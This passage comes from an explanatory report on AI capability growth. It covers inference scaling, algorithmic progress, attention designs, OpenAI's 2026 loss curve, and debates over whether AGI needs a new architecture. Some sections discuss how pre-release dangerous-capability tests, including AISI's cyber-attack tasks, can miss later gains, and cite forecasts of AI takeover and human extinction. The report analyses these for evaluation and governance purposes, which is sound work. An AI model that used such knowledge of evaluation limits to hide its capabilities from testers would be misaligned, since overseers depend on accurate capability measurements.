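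But with long reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and Berg mentioned this as a source of uncertainty. The philosopher Toby Ord corrected for it in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He plotted the newer model's scores against the length of its answers and drew a line through them to estimate its score at the older model's length. He credited training only with the improvement that remained at that length.

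| Test | Total gain in points | At the same answer length | From longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 34 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice AIME problems | 49 | 4 | 45 | 92% |

A straight line can't be right near 0% or 100%, and in the last row it probably overstates how much of the gain came from longer answers. When Ord used curves that level off, that share was smaller but still most of the gain. The analysis covers one pair of models from one company. It measures gains in percentage points, whereas Ho and Berg used multiples of compute, so the two splits would differ somewhat even with the same correction.

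The bigger problem is that the two causes work together. On MATH, training without longer answers adds 6 points, and both together add 34, but the gain from longer answers without the training is unknown. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have gained the other 28 points just by writing 30 times as much, they could be credited to length. That seems unlikely, because some of the openings that made the base model Olmo write twice as much lowered its score, and Ord himself says that training teaches a model to use long answers productively. Most of the 28 points probably needed both causes, so they can't be meaningfully divided between the two.

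Ord's figures show that limiting the length of the answers removes most of the improvement on these tests. This matters in practice because a developer pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time someone asks a question.

### Whether the extra cost lasts

Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argued that reinforcement learning scales poorly and that future progress would therefore depend on using more and more computation per answer. His main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. They show the AIME score rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more computation per answer, but from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain, with 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning. At that rate, matching the first gain would take 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning.

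In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that most of the gain comes with longer answers but doubts the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes and training methods have since improved. In a study at much smaller scale, the same increase in compute produced more than twice as much improvement with one newer method as with an older one.

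Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Some of the apparent saving may come from small models that do better on benchmarks than in real use.

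Inference bills can also rise because models are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more on the same task. Suppose a model costs $10 to run on a task that takes a person one hour. If its successor costs $80 on a task that takes a person eight hours, AI labor has not become more expensive. If the successor costs $80 on the one-hour task, AI labor has become more expensive, and if that trend continues, a person will soon be cheaper.

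Ord thought it plausible that the cost of the best performance on METR's tasks was growing exponentially, perhaps faster than the length of the tasks. In METR's data on successful runs, however, the typical cost of tasks near the limit of what each model could do stayed around 3% of what a person would charge, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Successful runs tend to cost less than failed ones, so the 3% figure may be too low, but this matters less for the trend.

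### Why a test before release can miss later gains

A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities has to choose how many tokens to allow and which harness to use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much the token limit matters by giving agents 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limit. The agents could use compaction and submit up to 999 answers. The models' weights stayed the same.

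AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. The effect was larger for cybersecurity. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million, they reached the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. No model finished a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. But on a set of health questions, extra tokens stopped helping early. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work.

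Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the limit also affected how fast AI seemed to improve. The trend in cybersecurity over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) had already concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. A compute-equivalent gain measured at one budget may likewise be much larger or smaller at another.

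These results matter for safety because a budget that looks unrealistic at release may become realistic later. The 50-million-token runs used 20 times as many tokens as the smaller ones. If the cost of a given ability falls 5 to 10 times a year, matching the results of the larger runs will cost only as much as the smaller runs did after roughly 16 to 22 months.

Many more people can also improve an existing model than can train a leading one. In 2023 the compute for training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, whereas fine-tuning sometimes took less than 0.01% of a model's training compute and a new prompt took none. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended testing models with the best techniques available and treating the result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. They also recommended a safety buffer, which means restricting a model before it reaches a dangerous level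 of capability, so that later improvements don't take it past that level.

The size of the buffer depends on the gain one expects. Suppose a model would become dangerous at training compute $D$ without any later techniques, and that those techniques could add a gain $g$. Restrictions then have to begin at

$$\frac{D}{g}$$

To allow for a gain of 10, the rules must begin at a tenth of the training compute, and a gain of 100 lowers that to a hundredth, where they cover many harmless models. How many harmless models a buffer covers therefore depends on how gains combine and grow with scale, which is uncertain.

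Anthropic's 2023 policy included a buffer without estimating $g$. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10% of the time, and a model reached a warning level if it passed at least half of the tasks. Davidson and colleagues note that a developer can use a smaller buffer if it monitors how customers use the model and can cut off dangerous uses. A developer that makes the weights public loses this option.

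Laws that count only training compute miss gains made after training. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* (2025) describes how the EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A model trained with $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations is below that threshold. A technique with a gain of 10 could let it perform some tasks as well as a model trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$, twice the threshold, but its official training compute would hardly change.

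## How much past progress came from new architectures

Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute, so a legal threshold measured in arithmetic operations covers more capable models each year. Some of these gains come from new architectures, and the rest come from better data, training settings and use of hardware. Estimates of the architectural share differ widely, mostly because researchers measure progress in different ways and from different starting points.

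### A halving every eight months

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the total gain at about 22,000-fold.

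Performance here means how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. To measure it, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, researchers look up the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average over all $n$ tokens:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Researchers call this number the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69.

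Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of weights, amount of training text and publication date. They estimated algorithmic progress as the improvement the formula attributes to the date. This method needs no new experiments, but training compute grew at a nearly steady rate over time, so the effects of compute and date are hard to separate.

The estimate leaves out chain-of-thought prompting, which would hardly have affected loss anyway. OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Writing out steps helps a model solve a math problem, but it doesn't change how well the network predicts the next word of a finished text. A study that measures progress by loss therefore counts changes to architecture, data and training settings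 but misses most of what prompts and harnesses contribute.

Ho and colleagues found that the transformer was worth almost two years of ordinary progress. If the compute needed halves every eight months, that is a little less than an eightfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' paper for a much higher figure, a 60-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers.

### Which inventions made the difference

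Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small transformer, swapped one modern component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Component | What it does | Gain from the modern version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Sits between the two multiplications in a feed-forward network | Small |
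| Positional encoding | Tells the network where each token is | Small |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how large each training update is | Negligible |
| Normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | Larger, but below 2 times |
| Optimizer | Turns errors into changes to the weights | Larger, but below 2 times |

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including one for replacing the LSTM with a transformer, gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but the team measured a 7.9-fold improvement when they combined the changes. Including published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and one further design change brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

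The team then looked for gains that grow with scale. They trained transformers with up to 29 million weights and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A transformer without its newer components improved with scale at nearly the same rate as the modern version, so those components gave a roughly constant gain.

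The transformer's lead grows because its loss falls faster as compute increases. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks as $C^{-\alpha}$ for a transformer and as $C^{-\beta}$ for an LSTM, where $C$ is training compute. The compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer, divided by what the transformer used, then grows as

$$C^{\,\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

With made-up exponents of 0.10 and 0.08, the ratio grows as $C^{0.25}$, so every 10,000-fold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage 10 times larger.

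The other large gain came from correcting how developers divided compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model and relatively little into more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla on the principle that weights and text should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as much text. The two recommendations give similar results for small models but diverge as models get larger.

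Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute of typical notable models in 2023. The gains multiply, so the last column shows each gain's share of the logarithm of the total.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes studied | 2.6 times | 12% |
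| Together | About 3,360 times | 100% |

Better data or many small inventions might explain the remaining factor of 6.5 between their total and 22,000. On these figures, one new architecture contributed far more than everything else combined. The Chinchilla correction didn't change the network's plan of operations, so it belongs with training settings.

But the figure of 352 is an extrapolation. The 2023 level is about a million times the compute at which the team's fitted curves begin, so small errors in the exponents have large effects. In the made-up example, changing the LSTM's exponent from 0.080 to 0.085 cuts the tenfold growth in the transformer's advantage to about fivefold. LSTMs may also have underperformed because researchers have spent far less effort learning how to train large ones. The size of the Chinchilla gain is uncertain too, because nobody knows which recipe many developers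 followed before 2022.

### How one invention can look like many

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) uses a simple example to show how scale-dependent gains affect an estimate like Ho and colleagues'. Suppose the transformer is $N$ times as efficient as an LSTM at 2018 scale and $10N$ times as efficient at 2025 scale, and nobody invents anything between those years. With $N = 20$ and a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the comparison looks like this.

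| Year | Compute used by the transformer | Compute an LSTM would need | Apparent gain over LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 20 | 20 times |
| 2025 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 200 times |

Developers in 2025 were using the same design as in 2018, and they got more out of it because they had bought more chips. A researcher who compares each year's best models with LSTMs will nevertheless report that algorithms became ten times as efficient in those seven years, or about 39% better every year.

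Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example in which the measured growth in efficiency depends entirely on the baseline. They imagine a series of increasingly large transformers that all share one improvement worth a constant factor of two. Efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against transformers without the improvement.

It isn't clear how much this affects the eight-month figure. One reader of Byrnes's essay noted that Ho and colleagues' data include many transformers of different sizes from different years. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the formula should in principle have shown no progress after 2018. The reader conceded that the link between date and compute makes the results very noisy. According to Byrnes, Anson Ho has since broadly agreed with Gundlach and colleagues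 about how the estimate treats scale-dependent gains, but has questioned whether such small experiments could detect every benefit.

The problem is smaller for comparisons over short periods. Tom Davidson, who helped devise the compute-equivalent gain, gives a hypothetical example in Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. A company trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken $10^{26}$, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3. If it runs the new methods at the 2025 scale, the old methods would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ to match them, for a gain of 2.5. The two figures are close because compute only tripled between the models, so the value of older inventions could not grow much.

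### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Byrnes argues that "algorithmic progress" combines several things that grow in different ways, and divides it into five categories.

| Category | Examples | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| The core learning method | The transformer, other changes to the network, optimizers | A large gain from the transformer, then probably less than 10 times since 2018 |
| Handling long texts | Attention that needs less memory | Very important, but no figure |
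| Fitting the work to the hardware | Lower-precision numbers, faster code for attention | Perhaps 20 times over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, filtering, training small models on large models' output | Important, but no general figure |
| Changes that aren't mainly about efficiency | Reasoning, human feedback, images, tools | No figure |

A tenfold gain since 2018 is about 30% a year, much slower than Ho and colleagues' rate. Gains from hardware work are limited because a chip can't be in use more than 100% of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit.

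As a check, Byrnes compared GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73. That is a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, better use of hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8, since

$$6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8 = 600$$

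Byrnes picked these factors to fit the total, so they show only that the account is possible.

Readers challenged several of the estimates. One argued that the field had produced more than 40 innovations, that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six of them, and that a single new optimizer, Muon, gave about a twofold gain. Gundlach's team replied that the paper covers only 2012 to 2023 and so excludes newer inventions. Byrnes first estimated the gain in the core method since 2018 at 3 to 5 times, then raised the estimate to 10 after such criticism.

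Another reader objected that the last category can be measured as efficiency, because a small model trained to reason can match a much larger one without that training. Ho and Berg estimated the gain this way, valuing reasoning at about ten times the training compute. The objection is right if researchers measure progress by test scores, but not if they use loss, which doesn't capture the gain from reasoning.

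In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a much higher estimate. He guessed that algorithmic gains had reached about 4x a year, up from the roughly 1.68x that a 2020 paper by his team had estimated. He wrote that companies regularly find small gains of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and occasionally very large ones of about 10x.

Byrnes reads this as implying at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years of work on transformers and finds that implausible. He suspects that part of the figure is double counting. Suppose a company keeps its chips busy 60% of the time, then buys more, and utilization falls to 40% because the chips have to wait for each other. Engineers then restore it to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who had already counted the new chips at the usual 60% would count the same improvement twice by adding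 that gain.

However, as one reader noted, Amodei gave 4 as the rate at the time of writing, not as the average since 2018. If the rate rose steadily from 1.68 in 2020 to 4 in 2025, the total over those five years would be about 120. That is still far above Byrnes's estimate for the core method, but Amodei's figure also includes running models more efficiently on hardware, and may include data. Public evidence can't settle the disagreement. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, while Amodei can see results that Anthropic doesn't publish.

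### How much came from data

Byrnes also cites Beren Millidge's essay "Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress". Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained models with many combinations of recipe and text, such as an old recipe with new text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

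With $10^{19}$ operations of training compute, six years of improvements in data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and improvements in recipes, which include architecture, optimizers and training settings, gave a 3.7-fold gain over the same length of time. The two gains were mostly independent, so a new recipe helped about as much with old text as with new. The combined gain was about 44-fold, with data accounting for roughly two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

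This seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who attribute 72% to the transformer alone. But Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the largest architectural gain came before the period they study. They also measure performance by benchmark scores, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. Training on educational web pages can make a model much better at answering science questions but not much better at predicting ordinary text, so studies that use loss tend to understate the value of data.

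Patel and Han warn against applying their result to the largest models. Small networks have little capacity, so the quality of their training text matters a great deal. Large ones can absorb a lot of mediocre text without harm, and strict filtering may leave too little text to train them. Patel and Han also think that efficiency is the wrong measure of what architecture research contributes. As models, datasets and clusters of chips grow, training becomes unstable or runs out of memory, and much architecture research has gone into solving these problems. A change that makes a training run possible may show no gain in a test on a small model, where these problems don't occur.

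### Mixture of experts and cheaper attention

Most architectural changes since 2017 have kept the transformer's plan of alternating attention and feed-forward layers. Amodei describes a typical one as "a tweak to the basic Transformer architecture that all of today's models use".

Mixture of experts changes the feed-forward part. Where an ordinary layer has one feed-forward network, this design has many, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. If $S(x)$ is the set of experts picked for the vector $x$, $E_i$ is one expert and $g_i$ is the importance the router gives it, the output is

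$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained further to make R1, has layers with 256 experts and one more that processes every token. The router picks 8 of the 256, so each token uses 9 of 257 experts, or about 3.5%. This lets the model store far more knowledge than would be practical to use on every token. Looping has the opposite effect, adding computation without adding weights. Inkling 2 Mini combines the two.

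Gundlach and colleagues estimate, based on other teams' results, that mixture of experts gives a gain of about 2x. Byrnes would allow 3x for DeepSeek's more refined version. Both figures are far below 352x, and a layer with a single expert that always runs is an ordinary layer, so the design looks like an adjustment. The gain may grow with scale, though, in which case small tests would underestimate it.

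Other changes reduce the memory that attention needs. A transformer layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. While generating text, the model stores the key and value of every earlier token for every head to avoid recomputing them. The table shows what a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer would have to store for a text of 100,000 tokens, if each key and each value has 128 numbers and each number takes 16 bits.

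| Type of attention | What the layer stores for each token | Numbers per token and layer | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (multi-head) | A key and a value for every head | 8,192 | 52 GB |
| Grouped-query, with 8 groups | A key and a value for every four heads | 2,048 | 13 GB |
| Latent, with a vector of 512 numbers | One short vector, from which it recovers keys and values | 512 | 3.3 GB |
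| Multi-query | One key and one value for all heads | 256 | 1.6 GB |

Multi-query attention came out in 2019 and made long texts practical, but models that used it performed somewhat worse. According to Byrnes, grouped-query and latent attention recovered most of that loss while keeping memory use low. Both are clear cases of a continuum within architecture. In grouped-query attention, for example, a designer can choose any number of groups from one, which gives multi-query attention, to the number of heads, which gives ordinary attention.

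Linear attention is a larger change. In its simplest form, it drops the softmax function and uses the match between a query $q_t$ and a key $k_j$ directly as the weight on the value $v_j$. The sum over earlier tokens can then be rearranged:

$$\sum_{j \le t} (q_t \cdot k_j)\, v_j = S_t\, q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^T$$

The matrix $S_t$ summarizes the text so far, and the layer updates it once per token. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, $S_t$ contains 16,384 numbers per head, as many as ordinary attention stores for 64 tokens, and it stays that size however long the text becomes. Total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than to its square as in ordinary attention.

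The layer updates $S_t$ as a recurrent network updates its hidden state. Linear attention therefore brings back the running summary that the transformer had replaced. This summary has a fixed size, so it can't preserve every detail of a long enough text. Linear attention still keeps the transformer's main advantage in training, because the update only adds terms and a chip can compute many positions at once.

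Linear attention arguably counts as a new architecture under the earlier test for a difference in kind. Its memory use stays constant as the text grows, while even the most compressed of the other designs needs more memory for each added token. But designers can use it in some layers and ordinary attention in the rest, and the proportion is again a matter of degree.

### The faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026

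In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published results that show how quickly the company's pre-training has improved. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use loss as a shared measure for safety standards and reported losses for OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured these losses on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The table lists some of the values that overfeed.news took from the post. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability that the model assigned to the right token.

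| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for METR, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

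AI as a whole kept improving quickly during the slow period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had a loss close to that of GPT-4 almost three years earlier, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. Better architectures and better pre-training data can't easily explain that improvement, since both would normally lower the loss.

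Some of the apparent acceleration could come from the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which may affect the comparison. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artifact, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely.

If the acceleration is real, nobody outside OpenAI knows what caused it. The most ordinary explanation comes from a comment on an online forum, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026. It could then release the benefits of two years of research at once and catch up quickly by using compute it hadn't been able to use before. The timing fits a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a model from that period combined two years of research. gw offers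 this as the default until someone finds a better explanation, not as an established fact.

A new architecture could also cause a sudden drop in loss. Press reports said that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which would be an obvious candidate, but no public evidence confirms this or connects recurrent depth to the model's lower loss.

Raschka would like to see the same chart drawn against training compute instead of time, which would show whether OpenAI's models improved because they were bigger or because the methods were better. Figures from Anthropic, a competitor, suggest that compute isn't always the main reason. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's falling loss curve in December. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that most Claude models released in 2026 were each trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations,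 many with far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Even a chart against compute wouldn't separate the effect of architecture from that of data. That would take experiments like Patel and Han's, training old designs on new text, at a scale only a few companies can afford.

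## Whether AI design advances by small steps or leaps

The transformer's large share of past gains matters for forecasts because many people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can, to need another invention of that size. They often infer that AGI is far away. The full argument has five steps:

1. Language models will never become AGI, whatever their size, training or prompts.
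2. AGI therefore needs a new architecture, at least as different from today's models as the transformer was from recurrent networks.
3. Inventions of that size are rare, so the next one is probably decades away.
4. Turning it into a working system will take several more years.
5. AGI is therefore distant, and its risks can wait.

Only steps 3 and 4 concern time, so a person can accept steps 1 and 2 and still expect AGI soon. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Steven Byrnes all defend step 1 but disagree about much of the rest.

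### What LeCun, Marcus and Byrnes think is missing

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, left Meta to start a company called AMI Labs. In an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes three limits of language models. They learn to predict every detail of their input, which works for text because a model can give a probability to every token in a vocabulary. Nobody can do the same for every possible frame of a video. They also lack a world model, which predicts the next state of the world $s_{t+1}$ from the current state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$:

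$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

A system with such a model could simulate sequences of actions and pick one that leads to its goal. The third limit is that developers fine-tune models on experts' answers, but these can't cover every question people might ask, and a model can fail badly on the rest.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns each observation into a shorter description that leaves out unpredictable details. A second network, the predictor, learns to predict the next description from the current one. Prediction becomes trivial if the encoder gives the same output for every observation, so the main difficulty is preventing this during training. JEPA mainly changes what the system learns to predict. LeCun's description doesn't specify the type of network, so the encoder and predictor could be transformers.

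LeCun thinks AGI still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path to human-level AI. He also says a system is no longer a "pure" language model if it generates many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. That makes step 1 easier to defend, but it also means some extensions of today's models would count as something new.

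Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He wants hybrid systems (neurosymbolic AI), in which neural networks recognize patterns and conventional programs help with reasoning and planning. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites a Tufts University experiment on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces one at a time. With three blocks, a hybrid succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural robot-control model. With four blocks, which the hybrid hadn't seen before, it succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models failed. The hybrid also used almost 100 times less energy. But its builders designed it for this task, and Marcus calls the neurosymbolic approach a starting point, not a panacea.

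At the World Science Festival, Marcus said that most recent progress had come from software around the models, and that this "harness is really symbolic AI". If he is right, every coding agent is already a neurosymbolic hybrid, and the new kind of design in step 2 has arrived without a new network. The remaining question would then be how much further the same approach can go.

Other prominent researchers reject Marcus's remedy. Scientific American reports that LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, and that Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, thinks adding hand-built symbolic parts is "probably a mistake". This disagreement makes it hard to estimate how far away the missing invention is, though it doesn't show that language models are enough.

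Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, is the most definite about what will replace language models and the least reassuring about what follows. He argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. His evidence is that the brain's design fits into a small genome, and that people with this same design invented farming, science and computers. Language models get their abilities mostly by imitating human text, which he thinks limits how capable they can become. He expects a brain-like kind of AI in "probably 5–25 years".

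Byrnes rejects step 4 completely. Once the new approach does anything impressive, he expects it to surpass people in essentially every field after at most about 30 person-years of further research, done within zero to two years. He guesses that a single consumer graphics chip could train a human-level system. He accepts the first two steps and concludes that people should prepare now, because the invention would come with little warning.

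These guesses depend on the brain's algorithm being simple and needing little compute, and nobody understands the algorithm well enough to check. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* suggested that the missing parts might resemble brain regions outside the cortex, in which case AGI would look like "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM".

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes's case against language models relies partly on a thought experiment he described in the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that the books don't answer, or extend the subject.

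Concepts in linear algebra build on one another. To understand eigenvectors, a student first needs to understand matrices and matrix multiplication. Weeks of study change the connections in the student's brain, so that sentences that once meant nothing start to make sense. A language model's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, and Byrnes thinks one forward pass has too few layers to build the whole chain of concepts.

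Another participant replied that written reasoning removes this limit, because each pass can build on what earlier passes wrote down. Byrnes answered that the model's notes are no different from a textbook, so if no textbook can explain eigenvectors to such a model in one pass, its own notes can't either. The other participant thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers.

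The dispute is over whether training would produce a model that learns new concepts from its own notes. Byrnes noted that nobody had run the experiment. The theorems about chain of thought don't settle this, because Byrnes accepts that a model could imitate any computer by writing out steps and still not understand the subject.

### Ruthenis and Kwa on leaps in design

Thane Ruthenis gave another version of the argument in *A Bear Case* (March 2025), predicting that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI. Somebody would eventually find a different approach, "probably in 2030s", which might be anything from a small change to the architecture to a completely new hybrid. Ruthenis guessed that the missing insights would take 5 to 15 years, and that human extinction would follow within a year by default. This version, too, rejects the reassuring conclusion in step 5.

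In the comments, a reader suggested that gradual changes to language models might add up to AGI, and that people might later call the result a new architecture. Ruthenis replied that technology doesn't advance that way, since nobody invented the airplane by improving carriages or the nuclear bomb by adjusting TNT. Gradual search needs a common material in which small changes connect any two designs and every design along the way is useful. Evolution has the genome and training has a network's weights, but Ruthenis argued that technology has no equivalent, and that the move from fully connected networks (in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next) to transformers "definitely wasn't continuous".

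Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, answered that steady progress doesn't require a smooth path between all possible designs. It requires only many sources of improvement, each of them small once people have found the easy ones. Kwa's example was the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. They had cut the training time 15-fold with 21 separate innovations in the optimizer, the attention, the number format, the code and almost every other part. If all 21 had helped equally, each would have made training about 14% faster, because

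$$1.14^{21} \approx 15$$

The speedrun is good evidence that small changes can produce a large gain, and the 15-fold figure already accounts for any overlap between their effects. But the competitors were improving a transformer throughout, so it provides little evidence about how people find the next kind of network.

The history of the transformer offers some support for both small steps and leaps. Kwa pointed out that researchers had to invent several other things between fully connected networks and transformers, and that only the last move, from the LSTM to the transformer, could count as a single step. A third commenter thought even that move was more than one step, because attention had appeared three years earlier and the transformer paper combined several ideas. Designs between the LSTM and the transformer also exist, such as linear attention, although researchers developed it after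 the transformer.

Kwa then separated two claims that the debate had mixed together: that well-funded technologies improve in sudden jumps, and that a technology is often replaced by one developed from different earlier technologies. Kwa accepted the second, and Ruthenis said that the point had always been continuity of design, not of performance. Ruthenis also withdrew the claim that technology has no common material, suggesting that the space of ideas people can conceive might be such a material.

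The two kinds of continuity can come apart in either direction, as these examples show.

| | Performance rose gradually | Performance jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Small change to the design | The NanoGPT speedrun | Olmo-3-7B went from 42% to 78% on MATH-500 when its answers began with "Okay" |
| Design with different ancestors | The first cars, only slightly better than horses | Rockets |

Ruthenis offered a guess about why a new design often brings only gradual gains. The new design starts out worse than the old one, people improve it in obscurity, and it becomes a product as soon as it is slightly better. A chart of the best available performance then shows no jump, even though the design is new.

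The transformer may have been a large change in design whose effects appeared gradually. Kwa found no obvious jump in a plot of language models' loss over time, only a possible change in slope of less than twofold. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with training compute, so its benefits could have increased gradually as companies bought more chips.

Kwa used this to criticize the end of Ruthenis's forecast. If little happens for eight years and one invention then leads to an AI takeover within a year, progress in that year would have to be about eight times as fast as before. Kwa thought it more likely that a somewhat different architecture would appear in 2027, overtake transformers in 2029 and then make progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast. The past trend is a reasonable guide if the next invention resembles the transformer, but Byrnes expects one that doesn't,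 and one earlier case isn't enough to rule that out.

### Alexander's calculation

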